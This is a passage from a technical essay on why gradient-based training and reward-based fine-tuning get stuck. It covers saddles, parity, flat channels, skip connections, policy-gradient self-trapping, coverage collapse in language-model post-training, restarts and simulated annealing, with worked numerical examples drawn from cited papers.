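The benefit of a second extra unit is less certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For a teacher with 17 units, the tables list 57.5% to 64.2% of runs as reaching the global minimum with one extra unit, and either 77.5% or 99.6% with two. All of these figures are far above the 13% for a student the same width as the teacher.

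A bigger network is therefore less likely to get stuck in a bad local optimum only if it has more units than the task requires. The number of units required is known exactly in these experiments, but nobody knows how many it would take to represent the structure of English text.

### How long a saddle can hold a run

The loss (x² − y²)/2 has a saddle at (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1 at every step. It takes y 73 steps to reach 1 if it starts at 0.001, and 145 if it starts at 0.000001.

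The delay can compound when a run meets several saddles in a row. Suppose the run first spends 100 steps in a region where y shrinks by 10% per step. At the saddle, y then takes about 111 steps to grow back to its original size at 10% per step, for a total of 211. If the way out of the next saddle is along another direction that has been shrinking all this time, escape takes another 233 steps. The total roughly doubles at each saddle and reaches nearly 300 million steps after 20 saddles.

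Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, proved that delays at saddles can grow exponentially, even on fairly natural functions with random starts. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, gives an example with only two adjustable quantities. Small random changes to the position prevent these delays. If a random change moves the run 0.001 in the escape direction at each saddle, the run in the example above spends at most 73 steps at any saddle and about 1,600 steps in total. Du and colleagues also show that gradient descent with such changes finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time. The noise in stochastic gradient descent can have a similar effect.

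These guarantees apply only to strict saddles, which have at least one direction of negative curvature. In such a direction, the slope grows in proportion to the distance from the saddle, so even a tiny displacement grows exponentially. A degenerate saddle can have a way down without any negative curvature.

Adding a third layer to the small linear network creates a saddle without negative curvature where all the weights are zero. The loss is now ½(1 − uvw)², which is about ½ − uvw near zero. Changing only one or two of the weights from zero doesn't affect the loss, and setting all three to 0.01 lowers it by only a millionth. With two layers, setting both weights to 0.01 lowers it by a ten-thousandth. If every weight starts at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, the weights reach 0.5 after about 40 steps with two layers, 1,000 with three and 50,000 with four. Kawaguchi proved that saddles without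 negative curvature exist in linear networks with two or more hidden layers, but not in those with one.

### Parity, where partial progress earns nothing

The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. With three bits, the correct answers are as follows.

| First two bits | Parity if the third is 0 | Parity if the third is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
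| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a network has learned to use the first two bits perfectly but ignores the third. Whatever the first two bits are, the answer is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the network can do no better than output ½, for an average squared error of ¼. A network that ignores all three bits can also output ½ and get the same error, so learning to use two of them does not reduce the error. With 20 bits, a network that used 19 of them would still do no better than one that used none.

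The task is even harder if the answer is the parity of only some of the bits and the network has to discover which ones. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is wrong about one bit scores no better than a guess that is wrong about ten. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible subsets, as many as the combinations of the 20-switch lock, and the score is just as little help in finding the right one.

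*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1990s theorem by Kearns that learners can't learn the whole class of parity functions in polynomial time if they see only averages over the data, measured with limited precision. Gradient descent is a learner of this kind, because a gradient is an average over examples. Yet a ReLU network can represent any parity function with a number of units proportional to the number of bits, so the difficulty is in finding the right weights.

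Furman and colleagues rule out bad local minima, under certain conditions, for a simpler type of model called a tree tensor network. Its units are arranged in a tree, and each unit combines the outputs of the units below it by multiplication, using a table of adjustable numbers. A unit can reproduce any logic gate, so the tree can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity.

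Their main theorem covers realisable targets, which are functions the network can represent exactly. For every such target, any local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is global. A minimum-norm point has the smallest sum of squared weights among all settings that compute the same function. For example, if the function depends only on the product of two weights, and that product must be 6, then weights of 2 and 3 have a sum of squares of 13, while two weights of √6 have the minimum sum, 12.

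This condition is less restrictive than it looks. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes very small steps, it stays at such points. A penalty on large weights also drives training towards them. But the theorem needs the condition. Furman and colleagues construct a spurious minimum whose squared weights sum to 14, when a sum of 8 would be enough for the same function. Even from there, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss rising along the way, though it may stay constant at first.

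For parity, they identify a different obstacle. Suppose every number in every unit's table is ½, so that the network gives equal weight to "odd" and "even" whatever the input. This is a saddle. For n bits, a move of length r away from it can lower the loss by at most a constant times

r^(n/2 + 1).

With r = 0.1, this is 10⁻³ for 4 bits, 10⁻⁹ for 16 and 10⁻³³ for 64, apart from the constant. The tree has n/2 units at the bottom, each of which reads two bits, and one unit at the top. The network's output can start to match parity only if all these units change together, because if any of them stays the same, the contributions of the others cancel. Furman and colleagues suspect that the true saddle is even flatter, and their numerical checks for 4 and 8 bits support this.

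They suggest that this saddle is a likely cause of the difficulty, but they don't prove that it determines how long training takes. Noise might let gradient descent escape by chance, though its effect at such flat saddles is an open question. The theorem does show that a task can be intractable for gradient descent even when there are no bad minima.

In most practical tasks, a partial solution scores better than none. A language model that has learned only how common each word is predicts text better than chance, and it improves further when it learns to use the previous word. This may be a large part of why such models can be trained, though nobody has a general account of which tasks give credit for partial solutions.

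### Channels that pass for minima

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found that a network whose loss has almost stopped falling is often in a long, nearly level channel rather than at a minimum. Along the channel, the input weights of two units become more and more alike, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

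Such a pair can approximate something that neither unit can compute alone. Let σ be the function each unit applies to its weighted input z, and let the pair compute

[σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε)] / (2ε).

As ε shrinks, the pair's combined output approaches the slope of σ at z. The output weights are 5 and −5 with ε = 0.1, and 50 and −50 with ε = 0.01. An exact match would require infinite weights. For a smooth σ, making ε ten times smaller makes the remaining error about a hundred times smaller. If the task requires this slope, shrinking ε always lowers the loss a little more, but the gain soon becomes hardly measurable. With several inputs, the pair approaches a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the inputs by a gate that depends on z.

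Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks from ordinary random starts and found a substantial chance of entering a channel on every dataset they tried, with a higher chance when the target function was rougher. Channels also appeared in networks with three hidden layers, sometimes in several layers at once. Runs that ended in a channel had training losses similar to those at ordinary minima.

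They also looked for traps where two units have identical input weights. In networks with up to five hidden units and no biases (adjustable constants added to each unit's input), 10% to 30% of runs ended in such a trap. Adding biases removed almost all of these traps.

### A direct path from input to output

Adding more units doesn't always remove spurious minima. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher network with two inputs and three ReLU units for which every student network with three or more units has a spurious minimum. This is consistent with the proofs that very wide networks train successfully, because a spurious minimum can exist even if training from random starting points doesn't lead to it.

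Zimmermann and colleagues then add a skip connection, which in their networks is an adjustable linear function that goes straight from the input to the output. It helps because ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. The first part is the same for z and −z, and the second is linear. If all output weights are 1, the loss without a skip connection splits in the same way:

loss = loss with |z|/2 in place of ReLU + ⅛|S − T|²,

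where S is the sum of the student's weight vectors and T is the sum of the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher's weight vectors all have length 1, and the student's match them except for one that points the opposite way. The first term is zero, because |z| doesn't depend on the sign of z. The second term is ½, because S and T differ by a vector of length 2. A skip connection can supply the missing linear part and bring the loss to zero while the unit stays reversed, so the state that traps an ordinary student becomes a global minimum.

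The theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. The teacher's output weights must be positive, and its weight vectors must all lie in one plane. If the student has at least as many units as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative output weights then has a loss of zero. The teacher in Huang and colleagues' experiments has 17 perpendicular weight vectors, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Large networks usually have skip connections around each block of layers, and Zimmermann and colleagues cite experiments in which these made training easier. Their theorem suggests a possible reason but doesn't establish it for such networks.

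### How far the small models reach

None of these studies measured the landscape of a large language model. The positive theorems rely on conditions that a language model doesn't meet. It isn't linear or infinitely wide, and its target is almost certainly not realisable, meaning that the model can't represent the true probabilities of text exactly. Furman and colleagues show that their result can fail without realisability. The negative results don't transfer directly to language models either. The traps with reversed units come from networks with one hidden layer and at most 22 units, and parity is unusually hard to learn by following gradients.

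The practical success of large networks shows that gradient descent finds useful weights, but not how close those weights are to the best possible. When a student network learns to match a teacher of equal width, the lowest possible loss is zero, so any higher final loss means that training failed to find the best weights. For a language model, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so when a run levels off, we can't tell from the loss curve alone whether it is at a good minimum, at a bad one, near a flat saddle or in a channel.

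When runs from different random starts finish with nearly the same loss, they may only have reached the same kind of bad local minimum. Researchers often find such agreement reassuring, and it would be strong evidence that the runs had avoided bad minima if those minima had widely scattered losses. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments with 17 units on each side, more than a quarter of the runs finished at the loss level with two reversed units, about twice as many as reached the global minimum.

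## Why does training on reward settle on poor behaviour?

A policy that trains on reward generates its own data, so once it stops giving a particular answer, training provides no more information about that answer. Supervised learning avoids this problem because the right answers come from outside the network.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the policy-gradient loss is the same as the loss for supervised learning on the correct answers the policy has just produced. This training set grows when the policy finds a new correct answer and shrinks when it stops giving an old one. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 100 tries contains a correct answer only about 10% of the time. In the other batches, the estimated gradient for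 that problem is zero.

### How the best answer loses ground while reward rises

Bad luck in sampling is only part of the trouble. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers to one question, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Each answer has an adjustable number θ, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each e^θ by the sum of all three. The exact policy gradient is then

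slope for an answer's logit = its probability × (its reward − expected reward).

The difference in brackets is the answer's advantage. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the expected reward is 0.82. With a step size of 1, the first step has these effects:

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Slope | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.097 |
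| Good | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.815 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.1 | −0.82 | −0.082 | 0.088 |

The expected reward rises to 0.831, but the best answer becomes less likely. Its logit increases, but the good answer's logit increases more, and the probabilities depend on how the logits compare. The best answer's probability keeps falling for about 30 steps, reaching about 0.076, while the expected reward rises to about 0.89. The best answer starts to recover only then, when the bad answer's probability has fallen to about 0.02.

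The bad answer causes the problem because it lowers the expected reward below 0.9, which gives the good answer a positive advantage. The good answer's high probability multiplies that advantage. If the policy gave only the best and good answers, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the expected reward would be 0.91 and the slopes would be 0.009 and −0.009, so the best answer's probability would rise from the first step.

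Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. When the policy gives the good answer almost every time, the best answer gains on it only if

probability of best / probability of bad ≥ (good reward − bad reward) / (2 × (best reward − good reward)).

With the rewards above, the best answer must be 4.5 times as likely as the bad one. If the good answer earned 0.99 instead of 0.9, the best answer would have to be 49.5 times as likely. A nearly optimal answer is therefore harder to escape than a mediocre one, though settling on it loses less reward. In Mei and Osband's own example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the ordinary policy gradient needs more than 7,000 steps to escape.

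Their remedy gives less weight to answers with negative advantage, especially rare ones. Its extreme form ignores all answers with negative advantage. The three slopes in the table then become 0.0098, −0.0016 and −0.0082, so the best answer gains immediately. Mei and Osband prove that the extreme form converges to the best policy when every answer has its own logit. They also construct a case where it fails because different situations share weights. The less extreme form was tested on a small network that classified handwritten digits and also shared weights. It still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient.

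### Convergence, eventually

In the three-answer example, the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the best answer. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a general version of this for policies with a separate logit for every action in every state. If the gradients are exact and every state has some chance of being the starting state, the policy approaches the best possible one as the number of gradient steps goes to infinity. A softmax probability never quite reaches zero, so there is always some slope towards the best action.

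We can see how small that slope can be from the example. The best answer's advantage is the gap between the highest reward and the expected reward, which is the remaining error. The slope for its logit is its probability times that error, and the whole gradient is at least as long as this one entry. Therefore

remaining error ≤ length of gradient / probability of the best answer.

Suppose the gradient has shrunk to 0.001. If the policy gives the best answer half the time, the remaining error is at most 0.002. But if it gives that answer once in 1,000 tries, the error could be as large as 1, so we can't judge how good the policy is from a tiny gradient alone.

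With many states, the bound depends on the lowest probability the policy gives to the best action in any state, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes. It also depends on how well the states the policy visits cover those an optimal policy would visit. Agarwal and colleagues point out that some such condition is unavoidable, because a policy that never reaches a rewarded state has a zero gradient.

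Training that is guaranteed to succeed eventually can still take a very long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the constant of proportionality depends on the starting logits and can be enormous. Adding a bonus for keeping the policy's entropy high makes the error shrink by a roughly constant factor per step instead, but the policy then converges to a slightly different optimum.

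Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how bad the constant can get. They construct an environment with at most three actions in each state. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions, training starts equally often in every state, and the gradients are exact. To bring the average error down to 0.07, the policy gradient still needs at least

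(c₁ / step size) × N^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps, where N is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The result covers discount factors above 0.96 and environments with enough states.

The environment contains a chain of key states, and the policy can't learn what to do in one of them until it has learned what to do in the earlier ones. The number of training steps each key state takes is at least roughly the number taken by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constant factors, if the first took 1,000 steps, the third would take at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. The delays compound because, until the policy learns the right action in one state, training keeps strengthening the wrong action in the next.

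The natural policy gradient avoids this worst case by changing each logit in proportion to the action's advantage, without multiplying by the action's probability. In the three-answer example, the logits would move in proportion to 0.18, 0.08 and −0.82, so the best answer would immediately start gaining on the good one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, this method reduces the error to ε in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. With γ = 0.96 and ε = 0.07, that is about 18,000 steps, however many states there are. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why PPO, which builds on the natural gradient, works better in practice than the plain policy gradient. But the guarantee assumes that the system knows every action's advantage, and a system that learns by sampling can't know the advantage of an action it never takes.

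### One rule for different situations

All these theorems apply to policies that can choose their actions in each state independently. Many systems can't do this, because they can't tell some states apart or because several agents each see only part of the situation. Policy-gradient training can then stop at a true local optimum instead of merely slowing down.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) illustrates this with two states, left and right. The policy can choose "go left" or "go right" in either state, but it must choose "go right" with the same probability in both. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right costs nothing. The discount factor is 0.8, and 60% of runs start on the left.

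If the policy always goes left, the total discounted cost is 5 from the left state and 6 from the right, or 5.4 on average. If it always goes right, the costs are 2 and 0, or 1.2 on average. But if the policy that always goes left goes right just once from the left state, its total discounted cost rises from 5 to 6.8, because crossing costs 2, coming back costs another 2, and it then stays on the left as before. The gradient therefore keeps the probability of "go right" at zero. Small gradient steps lead to this policy whenever the starting probability of "go right" is below about 0.32.

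A policy that could tell the two states apart would escape. It would first learn to go right from the right state, where doing so once lowers the cost from 6 to 4.8. Once it stayed on the right, crossing from the left would also become worthwhile.

The gradient misses the better policy because it measures the effect of a very small change. If the probability of "go right" rises from 0 to 0.001, the chance of going right on two particular steps is only one in a million. As the change shrinks, runs that go right two or more times become negligible compared with runs that do so once. The gradient therefore depends only on what happens when the policy goes right once and otherwise acts as before.

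DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to try each change for k steps in a row. The system samples a fixed rule, such as "always go right", follows it for k steps, and then samples again. The table shows what happens when a system that otherwise always goes left follows "always go right" for k steps. The last column weights the two changes in cost by how often the system would be in each state when it samples a rule.

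| Steps k | Cost from left (normally 5) | Cost from right (normally 6) | Weighted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 4.80 | +1.56 |
| 2 | 5.84 | 3.84 | +0.41 |
| 3 | 5.07 | 3.07 | −0.51 |

At k = 3, going right lowers the cost overall, and the trap disappears. DeWeese and Qu also prove that no stationary point of the k-step method is worse than the best fixed rule by more than 8γᵏg/(1 − γ), where g is the largest cost of a single step. For this example, the bound rules out the trap only when k is at least 14, so it is very conservative.

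The proof assumes that the system can learn any mixture of the allowed fixed rules, and there may be a huge number of these rules. Each estimate also takes more work as k grows. DeWeese and Qu tested the method on small examples and left larger experiments to future work.

### Searching ahead before each update

*Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to look further ahead. For each possible first action, the method finds the best sequence of m further actions and updates the policy with the value of that sequence. Tree search can choose each action separately, whereas the k-step method commits to one rule for the whole trial.

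Their simplest example is a ladder of five states with one reward, which the agent earns by choosing "right" in the last state. The agent starts in the first state with a policy that always goes left. It has to choose "right" five times to earn the reward, so the first choice plus a search of depth 4 is just enough to discover it. At depths 0 to 3 the policy doesn't change, and searching deeper than 4 brings no further benefit. The ordinary policy gradient can also solve the ladder if training starts equally often in all five states, but it learns slowly at first.

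In another example, the path to a reward of 1 passes through a state where the wrong action loses 10, and the starting policy takes that action. If training starts in every state, a policy trained with the ordinary gradient first learns to avoid this state, and learns to pass through it only after learning the right action there. With tree search, the policy heads for the reward from the start. Its return falls for a few steps because it still takes the wrong action, then rises quickly and reaches the best value much sooner.

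Tree search made little difference in a randomly generated environment where every state was easy to reach and rewards were plentiful. Koren and colleagues prove that deeper search shrinks the set of bad stationary points, and that only optimal policies remain at infinite depth. Using the method requires knowing, or being able to simulate, where each action leads. Koren and colleagues haven't yet developed a version that learns from samples with deep networks.

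### Coverage collapse

Language models usually start training on reward with an advantage that the ladder agent lacks. Their earlier training on text has produced a base model that already solves many problems some of the time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask whether training on reward makes good use of this start. (This is a different group from the one that studied student networks.)

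They measure the quality of a policy by its coverage. For one question, coverage is 1 divided by the probability that the policy gives an optimal answer, which equals the expected number of tries needed to get one. For several questions, coverage is the average over the questions, so smaller is better. A single hard question can dominate this average. If a policy gives an optimal answer to one question half the time and to another 1% of the time, its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

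In the three-answer example, coverage worsened from 10 to about 13 before it improved. The main theorem shows that it can worsen exponentially. For any error ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a question, with rewards no greater than 1, and a base model whose coverage is at most 6. REINFORCE starts from this model with exact gradients, a separate logit for each answer and a step size of at most 1/5. Before the error settles below ε, coverage reaches a value that grows like

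e^(constant/√ε),

and the number of steps is at least proportional to that value divided by the step size times √ε. If the constant were 1, coverage would reach about 3,000 for ε = 1/64 and about 485 million for ε = 1/400. The expected reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress followed by a very long plateau.

The base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so best-of-n sampling with 20 answers would find it about 97% of the time without any training. Training made that answer exponentially harder to reach.

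The theorem holds only if some answers earn partial credit, like the 0.9 in our example. If every answer to a single question earned either 0 or 1, the expected reward would equal the probability of a correct answer, so following the exact gradient couldn't raise one while lowering the other. With several questions, because the weights are shared, training can still raise the average reward while making a correct answer to a hard question less likely. Sampling noise can also make a correct answer less likely.

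### Why a penalty for leaving the base model doesn't help

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the base model, by subtracting λ times its KL divergence from the reference from the reward. The theorem holds for every λ, including zero, so the penalty does not guarantee protection for the best answer.

With a penalty, the best achievable policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

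base probability × e^(reward/λ).

In the three-answer example with λ = 1, the probabilities are 0.12 for the best answer, 0.84 for the good one and 0.04 for the bad one. The strong penalty keeps the policy close to the base model and leaves little room for improvement. For the best answer to have a probability of 0.91, λ must be about 1/44.

A penalty that weak offers hardly any protection. If the policy cut the best answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 and gave the difference to the good answer, the penalty would be only about 0.002, while the policy can gain up to 0.09 in reward by moving probability from the bad answer to the good one. Huang and colleagues find more generally that the penalty must be weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy, and that a penalty this weak has a strong effect only after coverage has collapsed.

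### Moving the reference

The solution they propose is to keep the penalty strong but reset the reference repeatedly to the latest policy. Training then consists of a series of stages, each of which improves the policy a little without letting it move far. If the policy reached the optimum of every stage exactly, each stage would multiply an answer's probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. With λ = 1, the three-answer example would develop like this:

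| Stages completed | Best | Good | Bad | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.841 | 0.043 | 0.873 |
| 10 | 0.254 | 0.746 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| 20 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.000 | 0.948 |
| 44 | 0.911 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.991 |

The best answer becomes more probable at every stage. After 44 stages, the policy matches the optimum for a fixed reference with λ = 1/44, so resetting the reference doesn't change the optimum. Resetting replaces one long optimisation, during which the best answer's probability can fall almost to zero, with 44 short ones.

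Real training reaches each stage's optimum only approximately, and the errors can build up. The second main theorem in Huang and colleagues' paper allows for this. If the KL divergence from the ideal result of each of T stages is at most

1 / (64 C T² log(eT)),

where C is the base model's coverage, then the final error is at most λ log(2C)/T. For most questions, the probability of an optimal answer also never falls below half of its value in the base model. With C = 6, λ = 1 and 100 stages, the final error is at most 0.025. The tolerance for each stage is strict, however, at about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

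Huang and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that an algorithm can meet such a tolerance. The policy's logits and the reward must both be linear functions of the same fixed features of the question and answer. This is like training only the last layer of a network when that layer's inputs are already good enough for the task. To reach an error of ε, a simplified PPO with resets then needs a number of steps roughly proportional to C/ε³, instead of an exponential number. They prove similar results for a simplified version of the method behind the Kimi language models.

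These formulas describe how the amount of training needed grows as ε shrinks, but their hidden constants make them a poor guide to the amount needed at any particular ε. Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation on a modified version of their hard question, with exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps. The method with resets kept improving, while REINFORCE spent a long time on a plateau.

Many training programs for language models take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, and either leave out the penalty or keep the reference fixed. The theory suggests running each stage for longer, under a stronger penalty. But it treats a whole answer as a single choice, whereas a language model chooses the words one at a time, and it doesn't cover tasks with several rounds of interaction. Whether coverage collapse causes large training runs to stall remains to be tested.

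### What happens to variety in language models

Policies do narrow during training on reward. Cui and colleagues (2025) studied the accompanying fall in the policy's entropy in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Entropy can fall whether a policy is getting better or worse. The entropy of the three-answer policy drops from 0.64 to about 0.36 (using natural logarithms) while the best answer becomes less likely, but it would drop to zero if the policy learned to give the best answer every time.

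Wang and colleagues measured variety and accuracy separately in a model small enough to analyse. They trained a one-layer Transformer (a small version of the type of neural network used for language models) to find paths between points in a random network of 100 points. The model learned first from example paths for about 20% of the pairs of points, and then from a reward for each valid path. When the reward training used the policy gradient, the variety of the model's paths kept falling even after every path for the training pairs was correct. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes lowered accuracy.

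The policy can keep narrowing after it reaches perfect accuracy because the basic version of the method doesn't subtract an average from the rewards. If two correct paths each have their own logit and a probability of 0.5, and the policy samples the first, a reward of 1 and a step size of 1 raise that path's probability to 0.73, so the policy is more likely to sample it again. Methods that subtract the group's average reward, such as GRPO, make no change once every answer in the group is correct. The narrowing after perfect accuracy may therefore not carry over to GRPO, though GRPO can still lose variety before that point.

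### Does reward training extend what a model can do?

If training on reward only makes a model's existing good answers more likely, the base model should be able to match the trained model given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when both had many attempts.

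An invented example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0.001. The table gives the average chance of solving a problem at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

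The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but its coverage has worsened from 26 to about 500. The policy will also be harder to improve on the hard problem with further training, because it now solves that problem only once in 1,000 tries.

A base model's success after many attempts can overstate its ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, or use problems whose answers are very hard to guess.

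ProRL (Liu et al., 2025), however, trains for much longer than usual, and its results suggest that a trained model can find solutions that its base model doesn't find through repeated sampling. ProRL also periodically resets its reference model. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers added the resets because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference came to dominate the loss and slowed learning. The gains are consistent with the theory of coverage collapse but don't confirm it, since longer training or a different choice of problems could also explain them.

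The two sets of results needn't contradict each other. Some training runs may narrow a model while others extend it, depending on their length, their problems and how they preserve variety. A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, so a "new" ability can only be one that the base model would almost never show. If a base model solves a problem once in a billion tries, reward on that problem alone will practically never teach it the solution. But because the model uses the same weights for every problem, practice on easier ones may make the solution likely enough for the policy to sample it.

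As of 2026 the dispute is unresolved. Huang and colleagues' guarantees apply to answers that the base model already gives reasonably often, and the resources required under their bounds grow with the base model's coverage. They leave for future work the questions of when training on reward can do more than amplify existing behaviour and which properties of the base model make that possible.

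## What gets a search out of a local optimum?

Extra units and skip connections remove some traps from neural networks, and reference resets and lookahead help policies trained on reward escape local optima. More general remedies change where the search starts, which moves it accepts, the shape of the landscape, the score, or the number of searchers.

### Starting again

The simplest remedy is to rerun the climber from new random starts and keep the best result. If a random start lands in the global optimum's basin with probability p, n starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It takes 1/p starts on average to reach that basin, and about 3/p for a 95% chance of reaching it when p is small.

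In the two-peak landscape f(x) = −x⁴ + 2x² + 0.5x, 53% of the starts between −2 and 2 lie to the right of the valley, on the same side as the higher peak. With small steps, at least one of five random starts reaches that peak 98% of the time. The student networks with 17 units reached the global minimum in 13.1% of runs, so 22 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Restarts require no knowledge of the landscape, and the runs can happen in parallel. But each restart takes as much computation as the first run, which rules out many restarts for a large language model. It can also be hard to know when to stop restarting, because usually nobody knows the best possible score.

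The method fails when p is tiny, which easily happens in problems with many parts. If a problem has 20 separate parts and a climb gets each one right half the time, on average one climb in 1,048,576 gets all 20 right. A climb that gets 19 parts right doesn't help the next climb, because a restart discards all 19.

### Accepting some losses

Simulated annealing keeps the current state but sometimes accepts a move that lowers the score. At each step the climber picks a neighbour at random. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a loss of size Δ with probability

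e^(−Δ/T),

where T is a number called the temperature. The name comes from metalworking, in which slow cooling lets a solid settle into a low-energy arrangement. The search likewise starts hot and cools down.

A climber on the lower peak of the two-peak landscape, near x = −0.93, is about 0.55 above the bottom of the valley. It accepts a jump to the bottom with probability 0.06 at a temperature of 0.2, and with probability 0.00002 at 0.05. Once in the valley, it can go up either side. The higher peak is about 1.55 above the valley, so at a temperature of 0.2 the climber accepts a jump down from there with probability 0.0004, which makes it about 150 times as likely to accept the jump from the lower peak.

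If the temperature is fixed and neighbours propose each other equally often, the climber's long-run probability of being in a state is proportional to e^(score/T). The two peaks differ in height by about 1, so at a temperature of 1 the top of the higher peak is only 2.7 times as likely as the top of the lower one. At 0.2 it is about 150 times as likely, but crossing the valley takes longer. Cooling is meant to combine the easy crossings of a high temperature with the strong bias towards the higher peak at a low one.

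How slowly must the temperature fall? Hajek answered this in 1988 in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. For each false peak, find the smallest drop that a climber can't avoid on its way to a higher state, and let D be the largest of these drops. If the temperature after t steps is

T = c / log(1 + t),

then the probability of being at a global optimum approaches 1 if and only if c is at least D.

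With this schedule, the chance of accepting a drop of D at step t is (1 + t)^(−D/c). If c equals D, the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity, so the climber keeps getting out however long it has been stuck. If c is only half of D, the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 0.64, so the climber may stay on the false peak forever.

This schedule is far too slow for most purposes. Suppose the best peak is 1 higher than a false peak and the valley between them is 10 deep, measured from the false peak. The temperature has to fall to about 0.22 before the search is 100 times as likely to be at the best peak as at the false one. With c = 10, that takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, steps.

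Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, add that the constants in such guarantees are often larger than the number of states, so the analysis can't show that annealing is better than trying every state. For very long runs, the known bound for a random walk that ignores the score is better than the bound for annealing.

Practitioners usually multiply the temperature by a fixed factor, such as 0.99, at every step. Robini and Reissman (2011), in *On simulated annealing with temperature-dependent energy and temperature-dependent communication*, describe Catoni's theoretical support for this choice. When the number of steps is limited to n, the worst-case chance of failure can't shrink faster than

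n^(−1/R),

apart from constant factors, and suitably chosen schedules of this exponential kind achieve that rate. To find R, divide the unavoidable drop from each state by the amount that state falls short of the best one, and take the largest result. In the two-peak landscape R is about 0.55, so ten times as many steps cut the chance of failure by a factor of about 60. In the example with the deep valley R is 10, and cutting the chance of failure by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as many steps. Annealing therefore works best where the valleys are shallow compared with what lies beyond them.

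Simulated annealing can also solve problems on which restarts fail. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example by Hajek with N identical parts that don't interact, each with three settings. At a suitable temperature, the expected time to reach the best state grows only as a fixed power of N, while restarted climbs do worse. A part in the wrong setting can cross its own valley while most of the others stay where they are. Someone who knew the parts were separate would optimise each one alone, but annealing doesn't use that information. This suggests it might also work when the parts interact weakly, though as of 1992 nobody had proved this.

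Annealing had mixed results on standard problems. In the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities, it did better than repeated local search with simple moves but consistently worse than the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, which uses more elaborate moves. In dividing a network into two parts with few links between them, annealing was at best about 5% better than the best traditional methods given the same computing time.

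### Noise in the gradient

Stochastic gradient descent takes uphill steps on the loss by accident, because each batch of examples gives a noisy slope. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, calculated how long such accidents take to carry a run to the global minimum. With normally distributed noise of variance σ² in every direction and step size η, the average time in their introductory example is roughly

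e^(2Δ/(ησ²)),

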